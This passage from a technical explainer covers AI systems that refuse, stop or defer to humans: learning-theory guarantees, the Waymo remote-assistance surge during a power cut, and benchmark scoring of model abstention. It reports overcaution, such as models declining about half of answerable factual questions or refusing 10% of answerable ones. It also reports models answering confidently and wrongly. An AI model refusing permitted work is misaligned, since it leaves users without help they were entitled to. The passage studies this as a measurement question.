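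The agent only has to stop by the time it first departs from the expert. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so no errors have compounded.

With a million candidate policies, 100,000 recordings of each kind and δ = 0.05, the paper's formulas limit needless stops to about 5% of training runs and excess cost in the test environment to about 22% of the highest cost a run can incur. Both limits shrink roughly as 1/√n, as in PQ learning, and neither depends directly on the number of steps.

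An expert who sometimes acts at random is harder to imitate. Two policies may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing, so the learner adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a limit. With such an expert, halving ε can take eight times as many labelled recordings instead of four times as many, even in a one-step task.

The guarantee also weakens if no candidate policy matches the expert's, especially on long tasks. A policy with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of differing from the expert's at each step will differ at least once in 63% of 1,000-step runs.

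As in PQ learning, the agent may stop very often in a test environment unlike the training one. Even when the shift is small, the agent incurs an extra penalty because its own actions can lead it into unfamiliar situations before it stops.

### Stopping in a safe place

The second condition covers only the time before the agent stops, so a car that parks on a railway crossing could satisfy it. Goel and colleagues therefore also consider a handover, in which the expert takes control when the agent stops. They compare the cost of the whole run with what it would have been if the expert had acted throughout, which includes any harm from handing over in a hopeless position.

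SeqRejectron can limit this cost too, because an agent that has behaved like the expert hands over control in a situation the expert could have reached alone. But the guarantee assumes that the expert takes over immediately and acts as in the recordings.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that asks for help can continue with its task. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is an error that cannot be repaired. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, which is the product of its chances in each round. With a 1 in 10,000 risk per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is only 37%.

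The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance. As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should approach zero.

The agent never observes how risky an action was, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers. To carry these over to new inputs, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If the agent meets input x but takes the mentor's action for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round differs from the mentor's by at most

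L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of X-rays with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure of distance would have to treat the two scans as dissimilar.

The 2024 algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers that weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It usually picks a policy at random according to these weights and follows it. But if the mentor has never recommended the policy's chosen action for a nearby input, the algorithm asks for help. It also asks at random from time to time to keep the weights up to date. The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the risk each time it does.

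If each input has n measurements, the agent makes at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) requests for help over T rounds, with further factors for the policy class and the spread of the inputs. The 2025 paper lowers the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2). For a million rounds, T raised to the lower exponent is about 32,000 with one measurement and 530,000 with ten, before constants and other factors. The bound grows with n because the agent may have to ask about every small region of the input space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

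### Why a few requests may not be enough

These guarantees require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if no error were catastrophic. For example, a class with finite VC dimension meets this requirement if the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too heavily in a small region.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with unrestricted policies must either keep asking for help or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which is small enough to satisfy local generalization with L = 1. Learning which action is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others.

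An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million rounds learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections. It therefore chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly avoid it.

### When actions have permanent effects

The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents whose actions can permanently change their situation. Its example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. An agent with no help or prior knowledge can only guess which is which.

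Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same place and acts alone. An agent that ends up in Hell is therefore not judged only on how well it acts there. They prove that the average regret per round and the rate of requests for help can both approach zero. In the proof, they treat a lasting departure from the mentor's path as a kind of catastrophe. If the agent's total extra risk of such a departure is R, it loses at most about R in expected reward per round, or about TR over T rounds.

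The agent must measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. The mentor must also answer every request. A bad mentor makes the guarantee nearly worthless. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may have the same chance.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a similar approach with an agent that reasons about every environment it considers possible and returns control to a trusted mentor when acting looks risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not trigger any given event with a simple enough description before a mentor does. A practical version would need a computable approximation, which the paper leaves to future work.

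### Managing without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe default. In each round, the agent can abstain for a reward of 0 or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

If extreme inputs are common enough, an agent can have an infinite expected loss when it tries the policy without checking how unfamiliar the input is. Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. If inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, this agent's average regret approaches zero.

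But if every input is very unfamiliar, a cautious agent always abstains and earns 0. It never finds out whether its policy would have earned 1 every time or been disastrous, though a mentor could tell it.

### The price of stopping and the price of a request

Neither Goel and colleagues nor Plaut and colleagues assign a penalty to refusal. The 2025 paper treats regret and requests for help as separate objectives because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other.

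A designer who knows the costs of stopping and asking can compare them. Suppose completing a delivery is worth $10 and each request costs $0.50 of the mentor's time. If stopping is safe but forfeits the whole $10, asking is better as long as the mentor answers in time and the rest of the trip needs fewer than 20 requests. The mentor's answers may also reduce the number of requests on later trips, while the agent learns nothing from a SeqRejectron stop.

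| Approach | What it assumes about the fallback | What is lost without a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stopping is acceptable; nobody has to take over | The rest of the task |
| Stop and hand over | The expert takes over immediately | The limit on the cost of the whole task |
| Ask and continue | A safe mentor answers every request before the agent acts | The guarantee against catastrophe |
| Abstain without help | A default action is always safe | The chance to learn safely about very unfamiliar inputs |

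### When every car asks at once

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, tested the assumption that help is available. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer.

In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, responses slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though ordinary congestion and other factors caused some of them.

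The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In Fortune (2025), self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

Even if agents rarely ask for help on average, an event that makes many ask at once can overwhelm the people answering. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, the assistants could handle 140 a minute, enough for each vehicle to ask about once every 21 minutes. If every vehicle asked after each ten minutes of driving, vehicles would wait an average of about 11 minutes for an answer, and more than half the fleet would be standing still.

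The delay caused by a request therefore depends on how many others are waiting, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. In its model, the system receives the correct label only after an expert has handled the case, so a backlog also delays learning. Waymo has since added alerts for surges in requests and a way to notify its cars of regional power outages, so that they request help less often.

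When experts have limited capacity, how cases are assigned also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) tested this with a loss of 1 for a missed positive and 0.285 for a false alarm. The classifier alone had an average loss of 14.1 per 100 cases. Assigning cases at random lowered this to 12.2, and a method that modelled the experts' decisions lowered it to 10.2.

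### How accurate people are on refused cases

An available helper may still be wrong, and the refusal rule can affect how often. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined which cases three common methods hand over. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training scans. When the methods handed over about 10% of all test scans, they handed over 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. Reviewers may therefore see a very different mix of cases from the one the system receives.

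The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as "smooth" or "non-smooth". A model had handed over all of these images. They randomly assigned each person a set that was evenly split, 90% smooth, or 90% non-smooth, and gave no feedback on the answers.

| Images shown | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on smooth images |
|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 75% | 72% |
| 90% smooth | 65% | 62% |
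| 90% non-smooth | 66% | 79% |

People did worse on whichever class was more common in their set. In the mostly smooth set, they got 86% of the non-smooth images right but only 62% of the smooth ones. The average of the two is 74%, almost the same as their accuracy with the even split. This helps explain why the statistical test found no significant overall effect of the mix, but a very strong effect that depended on the class.

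People may have expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven sets, they were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run, although this analysis was exploratory. If they had stopped paying attention to rare cases, they should have done worse on the rarer class.

This is good evidence that the mix affects accuracy, because the assignment was random and the images came from the same pool. It is weaker evidence of how accurate a hospital's reviewers would be, because the participants were not experts and the researchers had removed poor-quality and especially ambiguous images. The model was 82% accurate on the full galaxy dataset, but that figure includes the easier images it would normally keep.

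These results also complicate the choice of c, the cost of a refusal. If reviewers are wrong on 35% of refused cases, a refusal costs at least 0.35 on average, not counting their time, so an input on which the classifier has a 30% chance of error is worth answering. If reviewers are wrong on only 25%, the same input is worth refusing as long as their time adds less than 0.05 to the cost. Moving the threshold changes which cases are refused, which may change the reviewers' accuracy again. A designer therefore has to measure that accuracy on the cases the chosen rule refuses.

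## Testing a classifier that may refuse

The cases a system answers need testing as much as the ones it refuses. To judge a claim such as "99.9% accurate when it answers", a buyer also needs to know where the inputs came from, how many the system refused and how many answers someone checked.

### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

The tester should first describe the source of the test inputs precisely enough for someone else to collect more of them. For example, "every chest X-ray taken at two named hospitals in March, including repeats and bad exposures" is precise enough, but "chest X-rays" is too vague. If the tester discards blurry X-rays, the result applies to an easier distribution than the one the classifier will receive at the hospitals.

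The next step is to report coverage and selective risk on those inputs at the threshold the system will use. If the designer hasn't chosen a threshold or wants to compare systems, a risk-coverage curve shows both quantities at every threshold. To draw one, the tester sorts the test inputs by the system's confidence, highest first, and lets the system answer only the first, then the first two, and so on. Each step gives a point, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. The height of the curve at its right-hand end is the error rate when the system answers every input.

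Suppose two systems each get 100 of 1,000 test scans wrong if they never refuse:

| Coverage | Selective risk of system A | Selective risk of system B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 7% |
| 80% | 5% | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Over these five levels, the average is 6% for both systems. But a hospital that limits selective risk to 5% could use A for 80% of its scans and B for only 40%. With a 1% limit, it could use B for 20% of its scans and couldn't use A at any of these levels. The area doesn't show this difference because it weights every coverage level equally, including those at which nobody would run the system.

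The area also depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its refusals. A classifier that is wrong on 3% of inputs and refuses at random has an area of 3%, half that of A or B, although its refusals are useless.

*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) uses the area in a typical way, to rank six ways of choosing refusals on each of 15 synthetic datasets. The best method had an average rank of 2.47, compared with 5.27 for refusing at random, but it was statistically indistinguishable from another method with an average rank of 3.23. Ranking is a sensible way to find promising methods, but a clinic couldn't use the ranks to work out how many patients it could serve at a 1% error limit.

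### How many answers a bound needs

System B made no errors at 20% coverage, but that result comes from only 200 answers. If the true selective risk is r and the answered test cases are independent draws from one distribution, the chance of n answers without an error is

(1 − r)^n

For r = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the probability of seeing no errors is just under 5%, and it is lower for any higher risk. A tester who sees no errors in 3,000 answers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 0.1%. This is the bound of about 3/n mentioned earlier, so B's 200 correct answers support a bound of only 1.5%.

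A tester who finds a few errors needs many more answered cases to support the same 0.1% bound. The test requires about 4,700 answered cases with one error, 7,800 with three, and 17,000 with ten.

Refused cases don't count towards these totals. Getting 3,000 answers takes 5,000 inputs at 60% coverage and 150,000 at 2% coverage. Only the answered inputs need labels, since the tester can measure coverage by counting refusals.

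The calculation assumes the tester fixed the threshold before the test. If they try 100 thresholds on the same cases and keep the best, they need about 7,600 error-free answers for a bound that holds for all 100 at once. The calculation also assumes the cases are independent. If the 3,000 scans are ten scans each of 300 patients, and the system tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test supports a bound closer to 1%.

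Even an error-free test result holds only for the distribution that supplied the cases. Suppose one scanner model produces 0.05% of the answered scans, and the system gets every one of them wrong. A test of 3,000 answers has a 22% chance of including none of these scans. The 0.1% bound would still be true for the hospitals in the test, but every answer could be wrong at a hospital that uses only that scanner.

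### Why a test can't certify every distribution

Testing on more distributions helps to some extent. Suppose a tester wants to bound the error rate at 0.1% for each of ten hospitals, with 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold. The tester then needs about 5,300 answers without an error at each hospital. The bound also covers every mix of patients from the ten.

A guarantee from testing doesn't extend to every possible distribution, however many test sets are used. As in Ben-David and colleagues' proof, two labelling rules can agree on every test input but disagree on another input that the system answers. No test result can show which rule is true, and that one input might make up all of Q. The exceptions are systems that answer only inputs somebody has already checked, and tasks with so few inputs that a tester can try them all.

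Random testing rarely detects very rare errors. If a system is wrong on one answer in ten million, a random test of 3,000 answers will miss the problem 99.97% of the time. An adversary who finds an input that causes the error can submit it repeatedly.

A guarantee for all distributions has to come from a proof. A test score alone, however high, does not support a seller's claim that a classifier "works on any input."

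### What a tester can check instead

The proof's limit on false refusals is the easiest part to check, because the check needs only unlabeled inputs from P. If a system refuses 50 of 10,000 fresh inputs from P, its false refusal rate is at most about 0.63%, with 95% confidence. If a learner sees the whole batch before deciding what to refuse, strange inputs in the batch can change its decisions. The test batch must then contain both ordinary and strange inputs, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' experiment with handwritten letters.

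The proof's assumptions take more work to check. Under covariate shift, the labelling rule must stay the same. To check this, a hospital could have its current radiologists relabel 300 old training scans without seeing the original labels. If no label changes, at most about 1% of such scans would get a different label today. This check doesn't cover kinds of scan that never appeared in training, because they have no old labels to compare.

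The guarantee for algorithms such as Rejectron also depends on the search finding a rival rule when one exists. A failed search is easy to overlook because the algorithm then stops and answers everything that is left, just as it does when there is no rival to find. To check the search, a tester can pick a rule in the class that fits the training data but disagrees with the classifier on, say, 300 inputs, put those inputs in the batch, and see whether the search finds a rival that disagrees on at least as many. If it doesn't, the theorem doesn't apply to the program as built, even if its test scores are good.

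Stress sets test kinds of input that the designer expects to cause trouble, such as a new disease, a different camera or a question with no answer. They should be used alongside an ordinary set. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses 100 questions with the necessary context removed, so a program that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The paper therefore also uses a mixed set of 50 questions, some of which are answerable. When instructed to abstain if evidence was missing, two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, refused 10% of the answerable questions and answered none of the questions they should have refused.

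A tester can go further than a fixed stress set by repeatedly changing inputs to find one that the system answers wrongly instead of refusing. The search has to target the refusal rule as well as the classifier, or it will mostly find inputs that the classifier gets wrong but the system refuses. Finding a wrong answer proves that the system can make such errors, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it can't, because someone with the model's code and a week of computing time may find errors that 1,000 blind attempts missed. The tester should therefore report how many inputs they tried and what they knew about the system.

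The last check is to resubmit each misclassified input many times, both unchanged and with small variations. If the classifier's rule is fixed, the tester can only record how much damage the repeated error would do. A batch learner should start refusing copies once they exceed its error limit, and a filter that receives a moderator's labels should stop making the mistake soon after the first correction. If the system still misclassifies the small variations, it has probably memorised one input without correcting its rule.

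### Confidence targets for language models

A language model that can say "I don't know" is a selective classifier with a very large set of possible labels, so the same measures apply, but most tests of language models don't use them. *Why language models hallucinate*, the OpenAI paper by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, finds that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same about four older benchmarks. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average and a refusal scores zero, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

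Kalai and colleagues propose giving each question a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, and this simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only if p is above t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% means a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

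This is Chow's price of refusal on a different scale, with c = 1 − t. To convert a score into Chow's loss, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 1 − t:

| Response | Score | (1 − t) × (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 − t = c |
| Wrong | −t/(1 − t) | 1 |

A 90% target is therefore the same as c = 0.1.

Like Chow's loss, the score is limited because it averages over one set of questions. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the rest. At a 90% target, it scores 700 − 180 = 520 points, or 0.52 per question. It would score the same if the set had only 20 questions about drug doses and the model got all of them wrong, but someone who asked only about drug doses would then get a wrong answer every time.

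Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target. Otherwise, a model that refuses often does well when wrong answers are penalized heavily, and one that seldom refuses does well when penalties are light, so in general no model is best for every target unless it is always right. A model that is told the target can adjust to it, so one model may be best at every target. A tester can check whether a model adjusts by asking the same questions at several targets. Coverage should fall as the target rises, and if it stays the same, the model is not following the instruction. At a 90% target, no more than about 10% of the answers should be wrong.

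*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that look up documents before answering. It subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to an 80% target, but deliberately shows the systems only the questions and not this scoring rule. The score therefore measures how they behave with their default settings, which is useful to customers who will keep those settings but less fair to products that could have been more cautious if instructed to be.

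### Current results on factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and Hill-Smith, 2025) tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and implies a target of 50%. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a revised version in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, this version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools.

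At the start of November 2026, different models led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard on different measures. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

The definitions make it possible to work out how often the models were wrong. Fable 5.1's net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it got 22% of the questions wrong. For Carbon, the net score and hallucination rate together imply that it got about 59% right and a little under 5% wrong. We can then score the same responses with other penalties:

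| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Selective risk, counting partly right answers as refusals | 7% | 24% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (50% target) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 4 (80% target) | 40 | −20 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 (90% target) | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 scores highest if the penalty for a mistake is below about 0.54, which corresponds to a target of 35%. At any higher penalty, Carbon beats Fable 5.1. Argon, whose net score was no higher than 46, could overtake Carbon only at a penalty of roughly 4 or more. But the models weren't told about these penalties, and Fable 5.1 might refuse far more often if told that a mistake would lose it nine points. The table therefore compares default behaviour and doesn't show which model is better at judging its own knowledge.

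With 3,000 questions, the standard error of Fable 5.1's net score is about 1.5 points. Chance in the choice of questions could explain the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but Carbon's lead is too large for that. These figures predate several newer models. By November 18, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' overall index (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

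The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, including refusals, so it differs from both selective risk and joint error. In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't get right, or about 37% of all questions. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was about 39%, not 86%.

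The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and refuses 40. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among wrong answers and refusals, is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had refused and still gets 10 wrong, its selective risk falls from 17% to 11%, but its hallucination rate rises to 50%.

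Artificial Analysis' overall index includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components, with weights of 10% and 5%. A model that refuses every question has no hallucinations, so it gets 5 of the 15 points available from these two components. A model that answers every question, and gives no partly right answers, needs 50% accuracy to match that score.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe people, places and other entities. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama was wrong 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%. Accuracy alone would also have missed this difference, which arose because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. Caution left many questions unanswered here too, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declining about half.

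### Current results in radiology

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam, 2026) applies a similar score to diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. A model either answers "I don't know", which scores zero, or gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4. A high-confidence diagnosis earns full points if it is right and loses as many if it is wrong.

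The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model, close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led a third index, which measures whether a model answers reliably and hands uncertain cases to a specialist. Many open-weight and specialised medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, and the researchers said several models would have scored much better by refusing more.

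These results are good evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good refusals, but weaker evidence about the exact order of the models. Each case is worth up to ten points, and with only 200 cases, the standard error of Fable 5's total could be as high as 130, so the 231 points between it and the radiologists could be partly luck.

The penalty may also be too light for medicine. At high confidence, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so answering raises the expected score whenever the diagnosis is more likely right than wrong. A hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis five times as bad as a referral would want a target of 80%, and models that answer cases with even odds would rank lower.

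### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

Suppose model A gets 70% of legal questions right and 20% wrong, and 40% of software questions right and 40% wrong. Model B gets 50% right and 10% wrong in both fields. Each model refuses the rest. At a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, A scores 50 on law and 0 on software, while B scores 40 on each. With the same models and penalty, A scores higher overall, 45 to 40, if nine tenths of the questions are about law, but B scores higher, 40 to 25, if only half are.

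Real benchmarks also use a particular mix of cases, which rarely matches the customer's. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues describe the first version of their exam as "spectrum biased", with a focus on complex cases. Board-certified radiologists got 83% of those cases right, Gemini 3.0 Pro 51% and trainees 45%. The same model could have quite different coverage and selective risk at a hospital whose scans are mostly routine. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell though the models had not changed.

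Artificial Analysis also compared scores on the public and private questions, because models might have already seen the public ones. Across 86 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.991, and scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower. This suggests that leaked answers did not inflate the public scores much, but it doesn't show that either set is representative of what a particular customer will ask.

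A model's error rate also depends on the tools it can use. HalluHard tests models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, starting from 950 questions. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. A company that plans to use a model with search should therefore test it with search, on a sample of the company's own questions and with the penalty the company would choose for the model's mistakes.
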